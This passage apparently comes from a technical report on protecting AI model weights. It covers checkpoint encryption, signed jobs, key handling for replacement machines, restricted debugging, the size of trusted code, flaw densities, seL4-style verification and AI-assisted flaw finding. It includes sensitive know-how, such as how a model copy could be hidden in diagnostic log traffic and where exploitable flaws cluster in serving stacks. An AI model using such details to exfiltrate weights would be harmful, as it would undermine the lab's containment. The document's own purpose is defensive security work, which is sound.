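Only the machines that train the model have to read a checkpoint, so they can encrypt it before sending it to storage. At 5 gigabytes a second, one processor core could encrypt a server's 131 gigabytes in 26 seconds. Encrypting checkpoints takes far less computation than encrypting the traffic between accelerators, because checkpoints are much less frequent.

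| Layer | Needs unencrypted weights? | Ordinary cluster | Careful design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training program and checkpoint writer | Yes | A | A |
| Scheduler's agent on each machine | No | A | B, as a small launcher |
| Central scheduler | No | B | C |
| Storage servers and caches | No | A | C |
| Key server | Only the keys | Absent | B |
| Conversion tools and debuggers | Yes | A | A, or absent |

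The central scheduler can move to group C only if every machine checks for itself what it runs. The lab would sign the program, its settings and the list of machines allowed to take part. The scheduler could then tell a machine to start version 12 of the program as machine 31 of 96, but the machine would refuse anything the lab hadn't signed. A hostile scheduler could still stop the run or waste machine time.

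Storage servers that hold only ciphertext can still undo weeks of training by returning an old checkpoint, which would decrypt correctly. Each checkpoint therefore needs a signed record with its step number and the hash of every part, and the machines need a trusted place to look up the latest step number. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that producers attach signed, tamper-proof claims to AI models and related files.

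The checkpoint file format also affects how much code must be trusted. PyTorch's traditional checkpoints use Python's pickle format, so loading a file can run code contained in it. In a fixed training run, every array has a known size, so a checkpoint can consist of plain blocks of numbers with a short header, which leaves the loader almost nothing to parse. The machines need only two storage requests, one to save a block and one to fetch it, which are also the basic operations of object storage.

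### Keys for replacement machines

After a failure, a replacement machine needs the key before it can load its part of the checkpoint. A hostile scheduler could report a healthy machine as broken to get its own machine admitted. The key server should therefore rely on the new machine's attestation, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design for inference, rather than on the scheduler.

Thiergart and colleagues also want two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. Giving the key to a new machine would probably count as a critical operation. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. At those rates, the 20 failures in the example run would require about 5 to 15 replacements in 90 days, so two-person approval is practical. A cluster with a failure every 18 minutes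 has 80 a day, so people would have to approve spare machines in advance.

At that scale, a recovering machine may also get its data from other machines instead of storage. In Salpekar and colleagues' system, a group of GPUs that rejoins the run copies the state from the end of step n − 1 while the healthy groups compute step n. It then contributes a gradient of zero:

w_n = w_(n−1) − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + 0)

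Every group receives the same sum and applies the same update, so all of them finish the step with identical weights. Healthy machines place their state in main memory, and recovering machines fetch it over HTTP. This is fast, but the code that serves the state belongs to group A and has to check who is requesting it.

The draft SL5 standard goes further, calling for data to be decrypted only inside the accelerator. The host would then write checkpoints it could not decrypt. This would complicate another of Meta's methods, which moves optimiser state to the host's memory to free space on the GPU. A GPU takes about 60 milliseconds to fetch a gigabyte back. A chip that could encrypt or decrypt only 6.1 gigabytes a second, like Huawei's Ascend, would take about 164 milliseconds to decrypt it.

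Separate keys for each checkpoint also let the lab make all copies of a checkpoint unreadable, even ones that engineers have forgotten in a cache or a backup, by deleting its key from every place that holds it.

### Changing the layout of a checkpoint

The example checkpoint has 64 parts, one for each accelerator in a copy of the model. If the lab later spreads each copy over 128 accelerators, a program has to divide the checkpoint again, which engineers call resharding. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes a production system that does this while loading a checkpoint, for several training frameworks and kinds of storage.

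Resharding at load time fits well with encryption because the only machines that decrypt the data are those that will hold the weights anyway. A separate conversion tool would need the keys, which would put the machine it runs on in group A. The lab should encrypt the checkpoint in small blocks so that a machine can fetch only the blocks it needs. At 64 megabytes each, there would be about 197,000 blocks. The encryption has to tie each block to its position, or a hostile storage server could swap two of them.

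A run with a fixed layout can avoid resharding until the end. Then the lab has to drop the optimiser's averages and round the weights, which reduces 12.6 terabytes to about 1.05 at 8 bits per weight. The training program could do this as its last step.

### Debugging without free access

Some faults are hard to find without looking at the weights. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring weights in a model with 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. A faulty server had produced wrong numbers without any error message, which is called silent data corruption. Numerical faults, including this kind, caused 37 of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, sometimes after days of work. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one silent corruption every week or two during Gemini's training.

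An engineer who can attach a debugger to the training program can read everything in its memory, even if storage is encrypted. Signed diagnostic tools with a fixed purpose could replace much of this access. For example, Meta repeats the same training steps on different servers, with settings that should give identical results, and compares the checkpoints. That comparison could use only hashes. A tool that searches for extreme weights could return only their positions.

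Logs need similar care. Meta's tool for finding stalled machines keeps up to about a megabyte of data per GPU and collects data every 5 to 20 seconds. If it fetched a full megabyte from each of 768 accelerators every 20 seconds, it would transfer 38 megabytes a second, and a 4-bit copy of the model could be hidden in that traffic in less than four hours. The analysis should therefore run inside the protected network, and only its conclusion should be sent out. That would usually be enough, since Meta's tool identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time in tests with about 1,500 artificial failures.

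### What a fixed inference service needs

A fixed service has much less to manage. Each server loads one encrypted file when it starts. Reading the 1.05-terabyte file from the server's own drives at 10 gigabytes a second takes less than two minutes. The server needs the decryption key only at startup, so two people could approve every start.

If each server holds a full copy of the model, the service doesn't need a scheduler either. The gateway sends requests to working servers, and a failed server can restart without restarting the others. At Meta's interruption rate in training, a single server would stop about once every 14 months, though inference may strain the hardware differently. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, where the vendor had to repair many of the faults, so spare servers would still be useful.

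This simplicity depends on the service staying small and fixed. If a model's experts are spread over many servers, one failure can interrupt all of them, and the service again needs software to coordinate recovery. Frequent new versions, such as the weight updates in reinforcement learning, also bring back regular transfers and key requests.

### From 2,000 lines to 3 million

The low counts below are estimates for a training run with a fixed layout and for an inference server that loads one file. They exclude the key server and the drives' firmware.

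| Job | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Start, watch and restart processes | 1,000 | 200 |
| Save and load checkpoints, or load one file | 1,500 | 300 |
| Encryption, signatures and key requests | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Exchange blocks with storage, or read a local drive | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 2,000 |

The high count is about 3 million lines for both. It adds the 2018 figure for Kubernetes to a guess of one million lines for a distributed storage system that holds unencrypted weights, and leaves out Ray and the container software. An ordinary inference service can easily use all of this software, though a fixed one needs almost none.

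Including the layers counted earlier, the trusted code totals about 46,000 to 15 million lines for training and about 35,000 to 15 million for inference. The training total counts a serving engine instead of a training loop. The loop could replace the engine for pretraining alone, but reinforcement learning needs both.

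## Whether less code means fewer exploitable flaws

The layers counted so far add up to about 35,000 lines of trusted code for the smallest inference stack, 46,000 for the smallest training stack and 15 million for the largest of either kind. The usual argument for a small stack is that programmers make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, so a program with 1% of the lines should have about 1% of the flaws. If d is the number of flaws per line and L is the number of lines, the expected number of flaws is

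F = d · L

A state attacker may need only one exploitable flaw. If flaws occur independently, the chance that the code has none is about e^(−F), where F is the expected number of flaws, so a lab can expect flawless code only if F is well below 1. F depends as much on the flaw density, d, as on the amount of code, L.

### Flaws per million lines

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter) studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. The study collected the flaws reported between 1998 and 2005 and traced each one to the version that introduced it. The code that existed in 1998 had 87 reported flaws in 10.1 million lines. It made up at least 61% of the last version in the study and accounted for 62% of the reported flaws, about what we would expect if the number of flaws per line were constant.

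The figure for C and C++ code in Google's Android system is much higher. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, puts it at about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. These flaws let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Android's code in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most such errors, has an estimated 0.2 per million lines.

| Code | Flaws per million lines | What the count covers |
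|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, code from before the study | 8.6 | Reported security flaws |
| OpenBSD, code changed in later versions | 0 to 33 | Reported security flaws |
| Android, C and C++ | about 1,000 | Memory-safety flaws |
| Android, Rust | 0.2 | Memory-safety flaws |

Multiplying three of these densities by the sizes of the stacks gives a rough idea of what shrinking the code could achieve:

| Density per million lines | 35,000 lines | 46,000 lines | 15 million lines |
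|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | 46 | 15,000 |
| 8.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 129 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 3 |

At Android's flaw density for C and C++, even the smallest stack would have dozens of flaws. At OpenBSD's density, the smallest inference stack would have about a 74% chance of having no flaws. The largest stack would probably have at least one flaw even at the Rust density. So a lab would need both little code and a low flaw density to have a good chance of avoiding flaws entirely.

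### Why the densities are unreliable

Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, only how many have been found. Ozment and Schechter point out that the number reported depends on how hard people look and how skilled they are, and that nobody records either. OpenBSD's figure is also low partly because Ozment and Schechter counted closely related flaws as one.

Their data on newer code fits the simple formula less well. One version changed about 0.4 million lines and had 14 reported flaws, while another changed 2.2 million and had only four, though some of those 2.2 million lines were only in renamed files. Across all the versions old enough to compare, larger changes tended to bring more flaws, but the link was not statistically significant (correlation 0.53, p = 0.18).

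The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, which Android's engineers caught before release. Much of that code is also new, so people have had less time to find flaws in it. Rust also prevents only certain kinds of error, and it would not stop a scheduler from accepting a job from a stranger.

Figures for ordinary defects are even harder to apply, partly because many such defects have nothing to do with security. Linux Today's *Analyzing 450 Million Lines of Software Code* (2013) reports about 0.7 defects per thousand lines in scans by Coverity, a tool that searches source code for likely errors. Coverity's results also varied confusingly with size. According to SecurityWeek, small open-source projects did better than proprietary ones, but proprietary projects did better above a million lines.

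### Where the published flaws lie

Flaws can be spread unevenly through a program, as they are in llama.cpp. In early 2024 its developers fixed several in the code that reads model files. Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* attributes them to insufficient checking of the input. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes another from July 2025, an integer overflow in the parser for the GGUF format. An integer overflow happens when the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it. The fix was incomplete, and the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* describes a similar overflow in the same file.

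Two more followed in 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) covers an overflow in the code that calculates an array's size, and Averlon's *CVE-2026-43629* covers one in the code that restores a saved KV cache. All four recent flaws could let a malformed file corrupt the program's memory, and none was in the matrix multiplication or attention code.

Public advisories for other parts of the stack show a similar pattern. The table gives examples, not full counts, so it can't show which component is safest.

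| Component | Lines | Class of flaw | Where it lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | about 350,000 | Four integer or buffer overflows | Reading model files and saved caches |
| vLLM | about 570,000 | Unsafe unpacking of data | Messages between processes and machines |
| SGLang | nearly 300,000 | Unsafe unpacking of data | Messages between processes |
| Nvidia's Triton Inference Server | no count | Out-of-bounds memory access | Memory shared between processes |
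| Nvidia's GPU driver | over 935,000 | Use of freed memory | Memory management |
| Nvidia's container toolkit | no count | Race condition | Starting containers |
| Ray | no count | Missing authentication | Accepting jobs |
| Slurm | about 550,000 | Faulty access control | Managing users and jobs |

Ray's developers dispute that theirs is a flaw, because they expect users to run Ray only on a trusted network.

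Few flaws turn up in the arithmetic, plausibly because a matrix multiplication of fixed size reads and writes the same addresses whatever the numbers are. Parsers and message handlers, by contrast, let outsiders influence lengths, addresses or commands. Some kernels, such as those for paged caches and mixtures of experts, do this too, so they need the same care as a parser. Security researchers also tend to search the code that strangers can reach, so some flaws in the arithmetic may have gone unnoticed.

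Most components in the table do jobs that a fixed service could drop or move to group C. A lab could also make a flaw in the file parser much harder to reach by checking a signature on the whole weights file before parsing any of it.

### What it took to prove seL4 correct

Another advantage of small programs is that people can prove things about them. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system kernel that does only the most basic jobs and leaves drivers and file systems to separate programs).

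Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* describes seL4 in 2009, when its first proof was complete. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of verified code. People wrote it and a program checked it. Designing, building and verifying seL4 took about 25 person-years, and the researchers thought they could do it again in under 10.

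The 2009 proof shows that the C code does only what its specification allows. Further proofs show that, in supported configurations, one program cannot change another's data or learn from it without permission. A lab could use this isolation to keep a flawed parser in one partition away from weights in another. It would not protect the weights from a flaw in their own partition.

A short program can still have many bugs per line before anyone verifies it, so small size alone is not a reliable safeguard. Testing and early use of the kernel turned up 16 bugs, and verification then found 144 more. That is about 19 bugs for every thousand verified lines, even though the kernel was small and experts had designed it with proof in mind. Not all of the bugs were security flaws.

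In the more than 15 years since, according to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code. People have found errors in the unverified parts, including boot code and support for several processor cores. The project's claim is hard to check independently, but the errors found in the unverified code make it more convincing.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains unproved. The proofs assume that the hardware works, that the assembly and boot code are correct, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly. They also assume that no device with direct access to memory misbehaves. That is a serious gap for an AI server, because accelerators and RDMA cards are exactly such devices. Their drivers would need their own proofs, or hardware would have to limit what the devices can reach.

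Timing leaks are another gap, because two programs that share a cache can affect each other's speed, so one may be able to work out which memory the other used. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work to prove that the kernel prevents this, for example by giving each program its own part of the cache.

In supported configurations, the proofs remove the compiler and linker from group B, the code that must be trusted, because an automatic tool checks the compiled machine code against the C code.

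If verification takes 10 person-years per 8,700 lines, the smallest inference stack would take about 40 person-years to verify, and the 15-million-line stack about 17,000. Both figures assume that effort grows in proportion to size, which is probably optimistic for large programs because more parts can affect one another. A well-funded lab could afford the first project, but the second is infeasible with 2009 methods.

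### Proofs for machine-learning software

RAND already recommends formal methods for the critical parts of its secure inference sites. According to a second-hand summary of a separate June 2026 RAND study, 23 experts considered both inference layers and training pipelines amenable to verification. That is encouraging for people who want to protect training, but experts' belief that a proof is possible is little evidence of how much work it would take.

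RAND has also funded a practical test. In its *High Voltage*, the software company Galois set out with Math, Inc. to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel's existing code for WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections. They plan to use AI to finish much faster than people could by hand. At the rate the seL4 researchers expected for a second attempt, 1,200 lines would take about 1.4 person-years. The test is relevant because even a tiny stack needs code that sets up encrypted connections, and because WireGuard's Linux code was not written to suit these particular tools.

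*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) deals with the model's mathematics instead. TorchLean is a framework inside Lean, the proof checker that LARK uses for kernels. Programmers define a model much as they would in PyTorch, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of operations. They use the same graph to run the model, train it and prove things about it. This avoids the common problem of proving something about an exported copy that differs slightly from the program people run.

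Its main result for training concerns backpropagation. Suppose a model applies operations f₁ to f_k in turn, and J_i is the matrix of derivatives of f_i. Given v, the effect of each output on the loss, backpropagation should compute

J₁ᵀ · J₂ᵀ · … · J_kᵀ · v

George and colleagues prove that their backward pass does this for any supported graph, as long as the gradient rule for each operation is correct. They also make the shape of every array part of its type, so a program that combines arrays of incompatible shapes doesn't compile.

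These checks would catch some but not all of the silent errors that can ruin a training run. A proof about gradients would not have revealed that Numbat drew its initial weights from too wide a range. The proof also does not cover the GPU or its driver and firmware. TorchLean can call CUDA kernels for speed, but George and colleagues treat them as unverified outside code.

TorchLean's theorems, like LARK's, concern correctness, not secrecy. A lab would need proofs like TorchLean's to detect errors in training and proofs like seL4's to keep the weights contained.

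### AI that finds flaws

AI has made flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. By May 2026 the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them.

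At those rates, an average project would have about four serious flaws. One index lists 64 dependencies for SGLang. If they were typical, they would have about 250 serious flaws in total. The real number could be very different, because projects vary greatly in size and the scan may not have included SGLang's dependencies.

Some of the results are hard to verify. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the data fishy and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. In June, VulnCheck found only 27 fixed flaws on Anthropic's public list. Anthropic says it withholds details so that attackers can't use them before a fix is available. Some evidence also comes from the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

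Fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. An attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws and exploit them before they are patched.

This strengthens the case for a small stack. A lab with 46,000 lines of its own code can scan all of them before deployment and fix whatever it finds, while a lab that depends on hundreds of outside projects has to wait for their maintainers or write its own fixes. At roughly ten tokens a line, the small program is about 460,000 tokens. Some current models can read that much at once, so they could look for flaws that involve several parts of the program. A newer model might still find something the lab's model missed.

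AI can also write proofs, an ability that helps attackers much less. As with LARK, the lab can rely on the proof checker without trusting the model. If AI makes proofs easier to write by as much as it seems to have made flaws easier to find, a lab will be able to verify much more code than seL4 contains. LARK's proofs are an early sign of this, but they covered only single kernels, not a whole engine.

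### Whether old code is safer than new code

The best argument against a rewrite is that old code has already lost many of its flaws. Google (2024) found that flaws in existing code decline roughly exponentially as people find and fix them. If λ is a flaw's average lifetime, the density after t years is

d(t) = d₀ · e^(−t/λ)

Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Android's history supports this. Its developers left most of the old code alone and wrote more of the new code in safer languages, and between 2019 and 2024 memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's flaws to 24%. Google concludes that developers don't need to throw away or rewrite all existing unsafe code.

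By the same formula, a rewrite in the same language and of the same quality has fewer flaws than the old code only if it is shorter by a factor of more than e^(t/λ). That factor is 3.4 to 7.4 for code that nobody has changed in five years, and about 130 to 3,000 for code that is 20 years old.

Serving engines easily pass this test, because SGLang is young and changes about 32 times a day, and mini-SGLang is 60 times shorter. The result is less clear for operating systems. The 17,000-line secure operating system counted earlier is about 118 times shorter than Linux on one server, which we guessed at 2 million lines. If all that Linux code were 20 years old, a new and unverified replacement might have more flaws. But much of it is newer, especially the drivers, and a verified kernel would change the comparison completely. A well-tested encryption routine may be worth keeping, since it is already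 short and its job rarely changes.

A rewrite in a safer language needs a much smaller reduction in size. If Rust lowered the density of memory-safety flaws only tenfold, far less than Android's figures suggest, new Rust code would have fewer of these flaws than five-year-old C code of the same length. Drivers and firmware are harder to write this way because they control hardware directly, which often requires switching off some of Rust's checks. About 4% of Android's Rust code does this. Google is nevertheless using Rust in firmware and working with Arm and the software company Collabora on a GPU driver in Rust.

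The figures for old code may also be too optimistic. Researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only after someone finds it, so the average leaves out flaws that nobody has found. With Google's lifetimes, only one flaw in roughly 700 to 50,000 should survive 27 years. Yet Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, whose developers had audited it carefully in the 1990s. Mythos Preview also found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library with a good reputation for security.

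If AI keeps finding flaws that people missed for decades, the age of code will become a weaker sign that it is safe. New code could also become as safe as old code sooner, because a few weeks of scanning by a lab can now replace some of the searching that used to take years of public use.
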